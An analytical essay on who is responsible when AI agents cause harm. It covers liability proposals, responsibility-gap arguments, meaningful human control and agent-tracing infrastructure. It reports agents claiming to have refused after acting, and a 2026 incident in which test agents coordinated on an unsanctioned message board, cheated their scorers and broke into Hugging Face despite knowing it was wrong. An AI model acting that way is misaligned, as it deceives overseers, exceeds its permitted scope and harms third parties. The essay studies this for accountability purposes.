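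Language models have since made this harder to judge. A current model asked whether to send a client's confidential drawing to a stranger will usually say no and give sensible reasons. But List's first condition also requires acting on the judgement, and in the *AgentAbstain* tests some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. Varying the reasons given to an agent would be a better test than asking for its opinion. A tester could tell the agent that the drawing is confidential and see whether it stops, then give it a worthless reason to send the drawing anyway, such as that Martin is in a hurry. An agent that stops the first time but then sends the drawing is responding to pressure, not to moral reasons.

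List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings, such as medicine, finance and war, only if either the system functions as a moral agent or a liability-transfer arrangement makes someone else fully answerable for what it does. The system or its legal representatives might also need assets or insurance to pay compensation. List wants to stop companies from handing risky decisions to a machine and then escaping the consequences by saying "the algorithm did it".

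Da Silva's reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, rejects both conditions. It argues that requiring moral agency is too onerous, because a program that diagnoses patients more accurately than doctors would be worth having even if it couldn't tell right from wrong. Regulators could check its performance and withdraw it if it became dangerous. This is a good objection to requiring moral agency of every system, but List would also allow the program if someone took on liability for it.

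Da Silva's more important argument is therefore the one against the transfer. The gap exists because nobody is fully responsible, so it is odd to fill it by choosing somebody and treating them as fully responsible. Some of a company's members have agreed to answer for it, but nobody has a comparable role towards a program that has kept changing since its developer sold it. If the law simply makes the company that uses the program pay, Da Silva thinks the ordinary reasons for corporate responsibility apply and AI needs no rule of its own.

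A badly designed transfer could also discourage a useful system. Suppose a hospital's doctors miss 100 tumours in every 10,000 scans, 20 of them through negligence, and the hospital pays £50,000 for each negligent miss. A program would miss only 60, but the hospital would have to pay for all of them. Its bill would rise from £1 million to £3 million, giving it a reason to keep the doctors even though they miss 40 more tumours.

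For medicine, Da Silva suggests no-fault insurance, which would compensate every victim without making anyone liable. Such insurance would not by itself deter carelessness.

Da Silva is right that a gap in responsibility doesn't by itself justify making someone pay. But people can have a duty to pay without being to blame, and deterrence justifies that duty, at least where the person who pays can make mistakes rarer. The terms of the duty matter a lot, though. If the hospital also had to pay for every tumour its doctors missed, the doctors would cost it £5 million, and switching to the program would save it £2 million.

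### What a machine might lack

Many arguments against machine responsibility rest on the claim that machines lack some capacity that responsibility requires. Hakli and Mäkelä point out in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016) that this approach is weak because engineers can always promise to build the missing capacity into the next generation.

Consciousness is often proposed as a condition for responsibility. Blame is partly meant to make someone feel guilty, so there seems little point in blaming something that feels nothing. But if consciousness is necessary, corporations can't be responsible either, because a corporation has no experiences apart from those of the people in it. Someone who wants to blame companies but not machines could say that a company meets the condition through its members, which an AI agent can't do. A language model's ability to write movingly about guilt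 doesn't settle whether it feels any, because it learned to write from people who do and might well produce the same sentences without feeling anything.

Sensitivity to moral reasons is easier to test, at least on List's account, because it shows in a system's behaviour. In 2016, Hakli and Mäkelä asked whether a robot would ever recognise that it should stop doing maths and go to save a buried child. A current language model given that story would easily recognise the reason, so the doubt is now whether such recognition reliably governs what an agent does. On List's account, companies pass this test because of their procedures, and a model that reliably acted on good reasons could pass too. But Hakli and Mäkelä also describe Raffaele Rodogno's stricter view that grasping morality requires feelings and an understanding of when they are appropriate. By that standard, a model could explain perfectly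 why leaking the drawing was wrong and still not understand it, and a company could understand it only through its employees.

Robert Sparrow's 2007 paper on military robots is about what can happen after the harm. According to Hakli and Mäkelä's summary, Sparrow argues that holding someone responsible requires at least the possibility of punishing them, and that robots are hard to punish because they can't suffer. (Sparrow uses this to argue against certain autonomous weapons, which also depends on whether any person is responsible for them.)

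If punishment requires suffering, this argument excludes corporations too. A fine may hurt shareholders and employees, but the company feels nothing. If punishment only requires losing something needed for one's goals, a company can be punished, and perhaps so could an AI agent that needed money to keep operating. It is less clear whether training a language model could count as punishment. Training can make a model less likely to repeat a mistake, which is one aim of punishment, but fixing a bug can do the same for ordinary software, and nobody would call that punishment.

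Hakli and Mäkelä grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers could build a robot with every capacity that moral agency requires, even consciousness. They think the robot might still not be responsible, because of where its motives came from. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth has thought carefully about her life and prefers a broader one, so their dean hires brainwashers who secretly replace her values with Ann's. Beth now loves working just as hard and approves when she reflects on it. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous, in the philosophical sense of governing herself, but Beth is not.

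Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot is in Beth's position. It may learn things its designers never expected, but it needs an initial goal to learn anything, such as a reward to maximise. The designers chose that goal, and the robot can't give it up. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they add that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible either. The furniture maker therefore couldn't pass any of the blame to its agent.

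Human beings don't choose their genes or their upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of outside influence matters, not merely its presence. Yet they also accept that a motive can be compelled even if no person put it there. Babies are averse to pain before they can control anything, and adults can't simply decide to drop that aversion, so it seems to fit Hakli and Mäkelä's description of a compelled motive. Unless engineering undermines responsibility more than evolution does, the argument counts against human responsibility too. They could answer that people can revise most of their values, like the mercenary in one of their examples who becomes a peace activist. But then the ability to revise one's values is the important difference, and a machine might acquire that ability whatever its history.

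They accept that similar reasoning counts against corporations, since a company's members choose its purpose and remain in control of what it does. Language models fit the argument less neatly than the robots it was about. Much of a model's behaviour comes from human writing, not from a goal that a designer wrote down. Developers do reward some answers over others in training, but it isn't obvious that the finished model wants the reward. Still, a model is quite like Beth in that developers deliberately train it towards chosen values, such as those in OpenAI's *Model Spec*, and it can't normally retrain itself to remove them.

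### Do people blame machines?

People may blame machines whatever philosophers conclude. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 Americans one of twelve versions of a short story about a farm where "Jarvis" uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. The season was either dry, so that many people fell ill, or rainy, so that nobody did. Each participant rated Jarvis's blame from 1 to 7.

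Blame depended far more on what Jarvis knew than on whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. Participants blamed the company about as much as the human. They blamed the robot somewhat less than the human in three of the four situations, but not when it knew nothing and nobody fell ill. Strangely, they also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suspect that after a serious harm, people look for a human who is really responsible instead of blaming the machine. This result is fragile because each version had only about 43 readers, and the difference was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it didn't.

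*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments, each with 200 people, about bail decisions, based on real cases from Florida. Participants blamed an AI and a human about equally for the same work and expected both to justify their decisions. But they were more willing to say that the human had a task or duty to protect the defendant's rights. Someone who blames an AI for a decision may therefore still not trust it with the duty to get the decision right.

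*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* describes the evidence as mixed and strongly dependent on context. Participants in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) blamed the AI more than the user when the AI chose harmful means to the user's innocent goal. But *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that when a human and an AI share moral responsibility as a team, people shift it towards the human.

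Even a consistent result wouldn't show that machines deserve blame, as Stuart and Kneer acknowledge. Their participants knew almost nothing about the robot except that it had artificial intelligence and could make its own decisions. They couldn't check whether it met List's conditions or had motives of its own. They also rated only Jarvis, so some may have blamed the robot because the survey gave them no way to blame the farm that used it.

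The findings still help predict what people will do. Stuart and Kneer argue that if blaming machines becomes widespread, it will matter morally and legally even if it is a mistake. For example, a jury that blames the furniture maker's agent may be more lenient towards the furniture maker.

### A person for some purposes

Courts have to decide cases before philosophers agree about consciousness. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) sets that question aside and treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society grants for practical reasons. It argues that a society can grant some of these without the others. An AI agent could, for instance, sign contracts and face sanctions without having a vote or being conscious.

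Leibo and colleagues use maritime law as their model for holding an AI agent responsible. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is in another country, hidden behind several shell companies. The victim can therefore bring a case against the ship itself. The court can arrest the ship, and sell it if the owner doesn't come forward to pay. Leibo and colleagues have in mind an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, there may be nobody else to sue.

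For such an agent, sanctions could include seizing its money, cutting its access to networks, or revoking a registration it needs to do business. Leibo and colleagues hope that sanctions would deter other agents, satisfy people's wish for retribution, take faulty agents out of service and teach agents to behave better. Seizing money has an advantage over the sanctions Floridi and Sanders describe, because the money can go to the victim. Deterrence is less certain, since it works only on agents that take the threat into account when they act.

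Ships also can't copy themselves, but an AI agent that loses its registration might start again as a copy under a new name, much as a dishonest trader closes one company and opens another. Leibo and colleagues describe two ways to prevent this. One is to give each agent a permanent, non-transferable identity, backed by money that it forfeits if it does harm. The other is to let agents operate only within registered relationships, so that a new copy needs a supervisor and an organisation willing to vouch for it. The supervisor could then face penalties as well.

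The main objection is that companies could use such agents to shed blame. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* found that people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed the company behind it less, and warns that companies could use AI as a scapegoat. Giving the agent its own legal status might strengthen the impression that it has a mind. Leibo and colleagues recognise part of the problem, noting that owners may already try to escape liability by arguing that they didn't control or foresee what their agent did.

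The proposal could also protect companies financially. Leibo and colleagues suggest a modern version of the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman slave owner could give a slave to do business with and that limited what the owner had to pay. Suppose the furniture maker puts £1,000 into such a fund for its agent, and a leaked drawing would cost the hotel £50,000. If the chance of a leak is 1 per cent, full liability makes it worth spending up to £500 to remove the risk, but with liability capped at the fund, it is worth spending only up to £10. After a leak, the hotel would have to bear the remaining £49,000 of its loss.

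The law could avoid this by treating the fund as an addition to the owner's liability rather than a limit on it. The hotel would take the £1,000 from the agent's fund and claim the rest from the furniture maker. Personhood helps victims most when no owner can be found, because they might otherwise get nothing. But even then, the agent can pay only if it has earned enough or someone made its owner set money aside before disappearing.

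## If the machine is not responsible, is any person?

The furniture maker is easier to find than an owner who has died, but finding the company doesn't show that anyone in it deserves blame for the leaked drawing. The manager asked for something reasonable, and no developer wrote an instruction to email Martin. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that machines that learn will cause more and more harms of this kind. The argument runs as follows:

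1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control, meaning that they could freely choose between different actions.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine can't predict or control some of what it does.
3. The machine can't bear the responsibility either.
4. So for some harms, nobody is responsible.

Matthias focuses on the makers and operators. With ordinary machines, whichever of them has control is responsible. If someone burns their house down with a candle that works normally, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. An operating manual passes control from the maker to the user by describing what the machine will do.

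A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this division. Matthias imagines a robot dog that tries different ways of walking, discovers that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a child. In another example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing them to miss an important meeting. The maker may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but the lift learns by trial and error, so the maker can't prevent every mistake along the way.

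Most of today's AI agents don't retrain themselves while they work. But their actions depend on emails and web pages the developer never saw, so the developer faces much the same difficulty. Matthias concluded that society must either give up machines that learn as they work, which seemed unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

### How much must a person foresee?

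The argument depends on a demanding standard of knowledge. Matthias considers a maker who knows that 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, and dismisses this knowledge as irrelevant to responsibility because a statistic doesn't rule out errors. But people are often to blame for taking a risk without knowing how it will turn out. A driver shouldn't overtake on a blind bend, for example, because they don't know whether a car is coming.

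Suppose the furniture maker's agent sends 2,000 emails a month and picks the wrong recipient once in every 1,000. The manager can't know which emails will go to the wrong person but can expect about two a month. If holding messages to new addresses for ten minutes would catch most of these mistakes with little inconvenience, a manager who knows this and doesn't do it is to blame for taking the risk. The manager is just as careless in a month when the wrong recipients delete both emails.

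Whether a harm was foreseeable also depends on how it is described. Nobody could have predicted that the agent would send this drawing to this Martin, but anyone could have predicted that it would sometimes email the wrong person. Similarly, people could have foreseen that a robot running around a flat might hurt a child, even if the robot dog's gallop surprised them. A description can also be too general. Everyone knows that something might go wrong, and it would be absurd to blame people for every harm on that basis. A reasonable test is whether someone could have worked out from the description which precaution to take. From "it might email the wrong person", they could have worked out that addresses needed checking, but "something might go wrong" is too vague to identify a precaution.

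On this view, many of Matthias's examples are not responsibility gaps, because somebody chose to run a risk they understood well enough. Some harms will still be of a kind that nobody had reason to expect.

### A war crime without a culprit

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to weapons that choose their own targets. In the paper's example, an aircraft controlled by an AI bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has not malfunctioned; it knows that the soldiers are surrendering and has reasons for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too expensive. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow finds no satisfactory candidate for blame among the programmers, the officer who ordered the mission and the machine. Sparrow argues that neither the programmers nor the officer made the decision if it really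 was the machine's own.

Matthias wanted morality and law to adapt to the responsibility gap, but Sparrow treats it as a reason not to use autonomous weapons. Sparrow argues that fighting a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death. Otherwise, in his view, an army treats its enemies like vermin, and their relatives can't find out who killed them and why. He accepts that blameless accidents happen in any war, but objects to a weapon that typically leaves nobody to hold responsible.

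But more than one person can be responsible for the same act. If an officer puts a soldier who has murdered prisoners in charge of new ones, the soldier's free decision to kill them doesn't excuse the officer. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also rejects Sparrow's conclusion, arguing that the military chain of command provides a way to determine who is responsible for what these weapons do. The comparison with the soldier is weaker the first time a weapon misbehaves, because no earlier incident has warned anyone. Even then, an officer who knows that nobody has tested the weapon around surrendering soldiers has a good reason not to send it.

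### Four different gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias and Sparrow describe only one of several problems.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | An avoidable car crash that nobody involved could individually have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to each other | A doctor who relies on AI can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
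| Public accountability | An explanation from public bodies to citizens | A contractor can't or won't say why its software made mistakes with welfare benefits |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability and motivation to fulfil it | Managers consider only the technical benefits of their product |

These gaps can exist even when the software doesn't learn. Large bureaucracies had similar problems long before AI, because so many people contributed to each decision. A company can close one gap and leave another open. If the furniture maker pays the hotel and dismisses the manager, it has dealt with compensation and blame, but it may still be unable to explain why its agent chose the wrong Martin.

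Closing the gap in active responsibility beforehand can help close the gap in culpability. Suppose the company makes one employee responsible for testing how the agent matches names to addresses, and gives them enough time and training. If the employee skips the test and a drawing leaks, it is clear whom to blame. Had nobody been given that job, each employee could reasonably say they thought someone else was doing it.

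### Is any blame missing?

Some philosophers doubt that the lack of a culprit is a problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe the view of Simpson and Müller, who point out that a bridge sometimes collapses even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and people accept that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if it reduces both the total risk and the risk to each person affected, and if its failure rate is as low as technically feasible.

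*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) surveys the debate and mentions Peter Königs, who questions whether responsibility gaps are a problem, and Daniel Tigard, who proposes a forward-looking responsibility to put things right. The title of Tigard's paper denies that AI creates a gap.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some harms are blameless, but object that Simpson and Müller assume an answer to the hardest question, what counts as reasonable care. Engineers know from long experience how much load a bridge must bear, but nobody has comparable experience of how many addresses a company should test before letting an agent send email. Until standards of reasonable care exist, a careless company can call almost any failure an accident. Still, once everyone has taken reasonable care, looking for a culprit is pointless.

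Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue that the real defect is a lack of control, not a lack of anyone to blame. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) similarly proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". This focus on control usefully corrects the weaker design rule. If the furniture maker's director signs a promise to answer for everything the agent does, that does not make the agent any less likely to leak a drawing.

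### Can someone simply accept responsibility?

Maximilian Kiener argues that people can voluntarily take responsibility even if they were not at fault. Nyholm and Lang propose something similar for medical AI whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Doctors and others involved would accept some moral responsibility for its mistakes even though, strictly speaking, they were not to blame. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest a "blank check" for military robots, with which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the robots do.

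The furniture maker's director could do this by ringing the hotel, apologising, and promising to pay for the leak and prevent another. That would give the hotel much of what it wants. It wouldn't make the director blameworthy, because volunteering doesn't make anyone careless. It also wouldn't satisfy the relatives of Sparrow's surrendering soldiers, who want to know who decided to kill the soldiers and why, which a general who agreed a year earlier to take responsibility for whatever the weapon did can't tell them.

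Voluntary responsibility also does little good if the volunteer has no power over the system. A company could pay a retired executive to accept the blame for its agents, much as it could list a shell company as their principal. Voluntary responsibility also fails if nobody volunteers. Trystan Goetze's idea of "moral entanglement" may help here, because it bases a form of vicarious responsibility on people's ties to what they have made. Parents whose child breaks a neighbour's window usually feel that they should apologise and pay, even if they supervised the child properly. Similarly, having built an agent may give a developer a reason to take responsibility for it that a stranger doesn't have.

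### Meaningful human control

People who worry more about control than blame need to say what kind of control is enough. In debates about autonomous weapons, many governments and campaigners have called for "meaningful human control" without defining it precisely. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control, based on the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of when people control their own actions.

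The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The furniture maker's manager would see the drawing's confidentiality as a reason not to send it to an outsider. To meet the condition, the agent would have to notice that Martin's address was outside the company and stop for that reason. An agent that stopped only because its mailbox was full would not meet it.

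The *tracing* condition requires that the outcome always be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. Naming someone is not enough because, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out, a person can take part without being in control, for example if the job is only to press a button when a light comes on. The person may lack information, be unable to influence the part of the process that matters, or misunderstand what the system can do. The furniture maker therefore needs someone who understands how its agent chooses addresses and can change the settings.

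A system can meet one condition and fail the other. If the IT administrator knows that the agent ignores confidentiality labels and lets it send drawings anyway, tracking fails, but people can trace the leak to someone who deserves blame. If an agent follows every label but nobody at the company understands why, tracking may succeed and tracing fail, which becomes a problem when the agent handles a file with no label.

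It is hard to decide whose reasons the agent should track. The purchasing manager may want speed, while the director wants secrecy. The hotel neither designed nor deployed the agent, so its interests count only if a duty to the hotel is among the relevant moral reasons of the people who did. It is also hard to say how reliably an agent must track reasons, since no agent will do so every time.

### When everyone did something harmless

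Tracing responsibility to a person is hardest when many people contributed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a car with a human driver and an automated driving system from the car's manufacturer. The car also uses software from two other companies and data from other drivers, while several agencies set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. After a crash, each of these contributors may have a legitimate excuse.

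*Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) considers harms that result from actions that are each morally neutral. Suppose a contractor set the furniture maker's address book to sort by first name, a colleague added a second Martin, and the manager typed "send it to Martin". None of them did anything wrong, but together they caused the leak.

Floridi proposes holding everyone who causally contributed to a harm fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. People can avoid responsibility by showing that they were not involved. The group then changes how it works and repeats the process until the results are acceptable. Everyone must know the rule beforehand, because its main purpose is to make them prevent the harm, not to punish them. Floridi bases the idea partly on strict liability, which applies regardless of fault, and partly on backpropagation, a method of training neural networks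 by sending errors backwards through the network.

Two Dutch court cases show how the rule might work. In the Netherlands, at most two cyclists may ride side by side. When a third joined two others, the Supreme Court ruled in 1948 that all three were fully responsible, because any of them could easily have ended the violation. On the river Merwede, up to three boats may moor side by side. When a fourth joined three others, the court ruled in 1931 that only the fourth was responsible, because moving would have been much harder for the others.

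Holding each contributor responsible for the whole loss can prevent harms that dividing the loss among them would not. In the earlier example, a 1 per cent chance of a £50,000 leak meant an average loss of £500. Suppose any one of five contributors could prevent the leak for £200. If they would split the loss equally, each expects to lose £100, so nobody spends the £200. If each might have to pay the whole loss, each has a reason to prevent the leak. But if they don't talk to each other, all five may spend the £200, for a total of £1,000 to avoid an average loss of £500.

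Floridi recognises that the rule could make people too cautious and discourage innovation. He suggests allocating responsibility according to how easily each person could have avoided the harm. That would be closer to real back propagation, which adjusts each connection according to its effect on the error instead of treating them all equally. Floridi also accepts that the rule will sometimes be unfair to someone who could have done nothing.

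### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga try to prove that, for some groups of people and AI agents, no acceptable way of dividing responsibility exists. Their paper, from April 2026, gives each participant a share of the responsibility for an outcome, and requires the shares to satisfy four axioms:

- **Attributability:** only participants who helped cause the outcome get a share.
- **Foreseeability bound:** nobody's share exceeds the probability that they could have assigned to this type of outcome, given what they knew and did.
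- **Non-vacuity:** at least one participant gets more than a negligible share.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies only if a person and an AI agent are part of the same feedback cycle. For example, a sales agent forecasts demand, a purchasing agent orders wood to match, and the manager's corrections to the orders influence the next forecast.

Each AI agent in the cycle has an autonomy score, which is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest score in the cycle, and let |C_min| be the number of participants in the smallest such cycle. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the cycle can foresee its outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the foreseeability bound, nobody's share can exceed that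 either, so

total of all shares ≤ |C_min| × (1 − Λ)

Completeness requires the total to be 1, which is impossible if

Λ > 1 − 1/|C_min|

This threshold is the Accountability Horizon. For the manager and the two agents, it is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If Λ is 0.8, each of the three can have a share of at most 0.2, so the total is at most 0.6, which leaves at least 40 per cent unassigned. The proof doesn't use non-vacuity. Tibebu and Shemtaga add that audits can't remove the problem unless they also reduce the agents' autonomy.

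The theorem's arithmetic is correct, but it shows much less than it seems to, partly because it allows shares of responsibility to go to software. Tibebu and Shemtaga's hospital example has a cycle of one physician and two AI agents, with a Λ of 0.175, far below the threshold. If only people can bear responsibility, the physician can take at most 82.5 per cent, and the rest belongs to nobody. The same problem arises at any level of autonomy above zero when the cycle includes only one person.

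The axioms can also conflict without any AI. Suppose a driver who overtakes on a blind bend has a 1 per cent chance of causing a crash, and then causes one. The foreseeability bound limits the driver's share of responsibility to 1 per cent, although most people would blame the driver entirely. Tibebu and Shemtaga prove that responsibility can be fully allocated below the threshold, but they exclude such cases by assuming that the participants' foresight adds up to at least 1. Without that assumption, there is no sharp boundary between groups that can allocate responsibility and groups that can't.

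The limit on foresight is also doubtful, because unpredictable actions can have predictable results. A hundred rolls of a die will almost certainly include a six, even though nobody can predict any single roll. Yet if the agents are completely autonomous, Λ is 1 and the limit is 0, which would mean that nobody could foresee the outcome. An intermediate step in the paper's appendix allows for how likely the outcome is anyway, but the final limit leaves this out.

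Finally, the formula favours longer cycles. With a Λ of 0.8, a cycle of five participants reaches a total of 1. The furniture maker could therefore return to the threshold by passing every correction through two more colleagues, even if neither of them understood the agents.

Tibebu and Shemtaga also tested the theorem on 3,000 random simulated groups, each with five people and five AI agents. The unallocated share was zero in every group below the threshold and positive in every group above it that had a suitable cycle. The program calculated that share from the theorem's own formula, so these results were guaranteed. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the simulations test only the model's internal consistency. Nobody has yet measured autonomy scores in real organisations.

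### Which axiom does strict liability give up?

Even if the theorem were sound, a society could avoid its conclusion by dropping an axiom, and existing legal rules do so. Under joint liability, for example, each of several parties may have to pay for the whole harm, although the victim collects only once.

| Rule for the leaked drawing | Who may have to pay | Axiom given up |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the company using the agent | The furniture maker, all of it | Foreseeability bound |
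| Joint liability for everyone who contributed | Each contributor, up to all of it | Foreseeability bound, and completeness if each counts as fully responsible |
| A public compensation fund | The fund, which caused nothing | Attributability and the foreseeability bound |
| Payment only in proportion to foresight | Each contributor, a small part | Completeness |

Under joint liability, three contributors who are each fully responsible, like Floridi's cyclists, have shares that add up to 3. If they then divide the cost among themselves, their payments add up to 1, but someone still pays more than the foreseeability bound allows. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint liability in support of completeness, but it achieves full compensation by exceeding that bound.

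The theorem is therefore mostly a quantitative version of Matthias's argument. If people can be responsible only for what they could foresee, and they could foresee little, some responsibility can't be assigned to anyone. That may be a good reason not to blame the furniture maker's manager for the whole leak, but the hotel can still demand an explanation from the company, and a court can still make the company pay.

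### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to cheat the software that scored them. METR found that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their tasks, but they joined anyway because they thought it would help the group.

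This case resembles Matthias's gap in that no person ordered the attack, and probably nobody predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves in this way. But OpenAI had given the agents the job of breaking into software, and had deliberately switched off cybersecurity filters for the tests. The general risk that the agents might attack something outside the test suggests a definite precaution, which is to make sure that they can't reach anything outside it.

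OpenAI may also have had more specific warnings. It has said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June. Staff who noticed this at the time and continued without better safeguards would be much easier to blame than staff who learned of it only afterwards. METR's report doesn't establish when they knew. (California has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was foreseeable.)

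The report also cannot establish whether this was a blameless accident of the kind Simpson and Müller describe. That depends on whether OpenAI had reduced the risk as far as feasible, and the investigation's agreed scope did not cover the effectiveness of the company's safeguards.

The tracking condition clearly failed. The instructions allowed the agents to use only one specified weakness in each test program, and they spent enormous effort getting around this rule. According to the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on LessWrong, at least one agent refused to take part after recognising the activity as malicious, so the relevant reason was available to the agents. As for tracing, the agents' actions lead back to the people at OpenAI who launched them, but it isn't clear whether any of these people understood how the agents would behave as a group.

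Floridi's rule would initially make every contributor fully responsible, perhaps including Hugging Face, whose weaknesses the agents exploited. But the case resembles the four boats more than the three cyclists. OpenAI could have stopped its own agents, while Hugging Face had to detect intruders.

The Accountability Horizon theorem probably doesn't apply to the agents METR describes, because it requires a person in the feedback cycle and those agents exchange messages only with one another. Once the last human is removed from a group of agents, the theorem no longer covers the group, but responsibility is hardly easier to assign.

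There was also a gap in moral accountability, because even the investigators had trouble understanding what the agents had done. They had only six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of words or word fragments long. They relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were running on that same model. METR found no specific case of the model lying but couldn't rule out that it had presented a misleading picture.

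OpenAI also limited the inquiry by choosing the dates it covered and keeping the right to remove non-public information. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. One LessWrong commenter was not satisfied and called for the kind of access and independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called for deeper investigations into whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. Such an investigation might identify a decision that someone at OpenAI should have made differently. Without one, OpenAI can explain the attack and repair the damage, but there is too little public evidence to say which of its employees,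 if any, deserve blame.

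## How can an action be traced to an accountable party?

Investigators can ask what a company's staff knew only if they know which company to ask. Suppose the furniture maker's agent pays a supplier £4,000 for walnut veneer, and the supplier cuts the veneer to size. The next morning the company's director tells the bank that nobody authorised the payment and asks for the money back. To settle who should bear the loss, someone has to work backwards from the payment to a person or company that can answer for it. Four things must hold:

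1. The bank can tell which agent sent the payment request.
2. Someone can prove who authorised the agent to pay, and up to what limit.
3. A record shows what the agent did, and nobody can alter it unnoticed.
4. The supplier, the bank or a court can reach the person or company at the end of the trail and impose consequences.

### Which agent was it?

Thousands of companies may use the same language model, so knowing which model made a payment does not show who was using it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes identifiers for agent instances. An instance is a model together with the tools, memory and history it has for one user. Its identifier would work like an aircraft's tail number, and could point to other information, such as which tools the agent may use.

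Connecting the agent to a person or company takes a second step, which Chan and colleagues call identity binding. Someone checks the identity of the person or company and links it to the agent or its actions. The link need not be public. Anyone can read a car's number plate, for example, but most people can't look up the owner.

Existing tools can partly trace an action. The bank knows whose account the money came from, and if the agent logged in with an access token, the bank can see which token. But a token belongs to a single service, so it can't connect the payment with the email in which the same agent ordered the veneer. It also can't show whether the request came from that agent or from a second agent that the first had started. An internet address is even less helpful, because it can change and several users can share it.

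An identifier could also carry certificates, such as one stating that a person reviews the agent's payments. A certificate is only as reliable as its issuer. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Edelman found in 2009 that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

### Who authorised it?

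Digital signatures can supply the second link. The purchasing manager and the agent each hold a private key, which is a secret number, and publish a matching public key. Each can sign a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

A manager signs a statement that an agent may pay approved suppliers up to £5,000 in total until Friday. The agent attaches the statement to its payment request and signs the request too. The bank checks both signatures and the limit before it pays. If a director later denies that anyone authorised the payment, the bank can produce the manager's signed statement. If the limit had been £2,000 and the bank had paid more, the bank would have to explain why.

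South and colleagues (2025) proposed adding signed delegation of this kind to OAuth 2 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "log in with Google". Their design also lets an agent pass on part of its authority to another agent. The purchasing agent could let a second agent spend up to £2,000 on varnish, and the bank would follow the chain of signatures back to the manager's.

A delegation chain needs a running total of spending as well as valid signatures. If the purchasing agent has a £5,000 budget and lets four helpers spend £2,000 each, every payment can pass the checks even though the helpers spend £8,000 in total. A signature proves that someone used the manager's key, but not that the manager read the statement before signing it.

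### A record that nobody can quietly change

The furniture maker keeps its agent's log and may have the most to gain from changing it. A common protection is to store in each entry a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole previous entry. If someone changes "£4,000" to "£400", the fingerprint in the next entry no longer matches. The company could still hide the change by recalculating every later fingerprint, unless an outsider holds a copy of the latest one. Fingerprints also can't reveal an action that the agent never logged.

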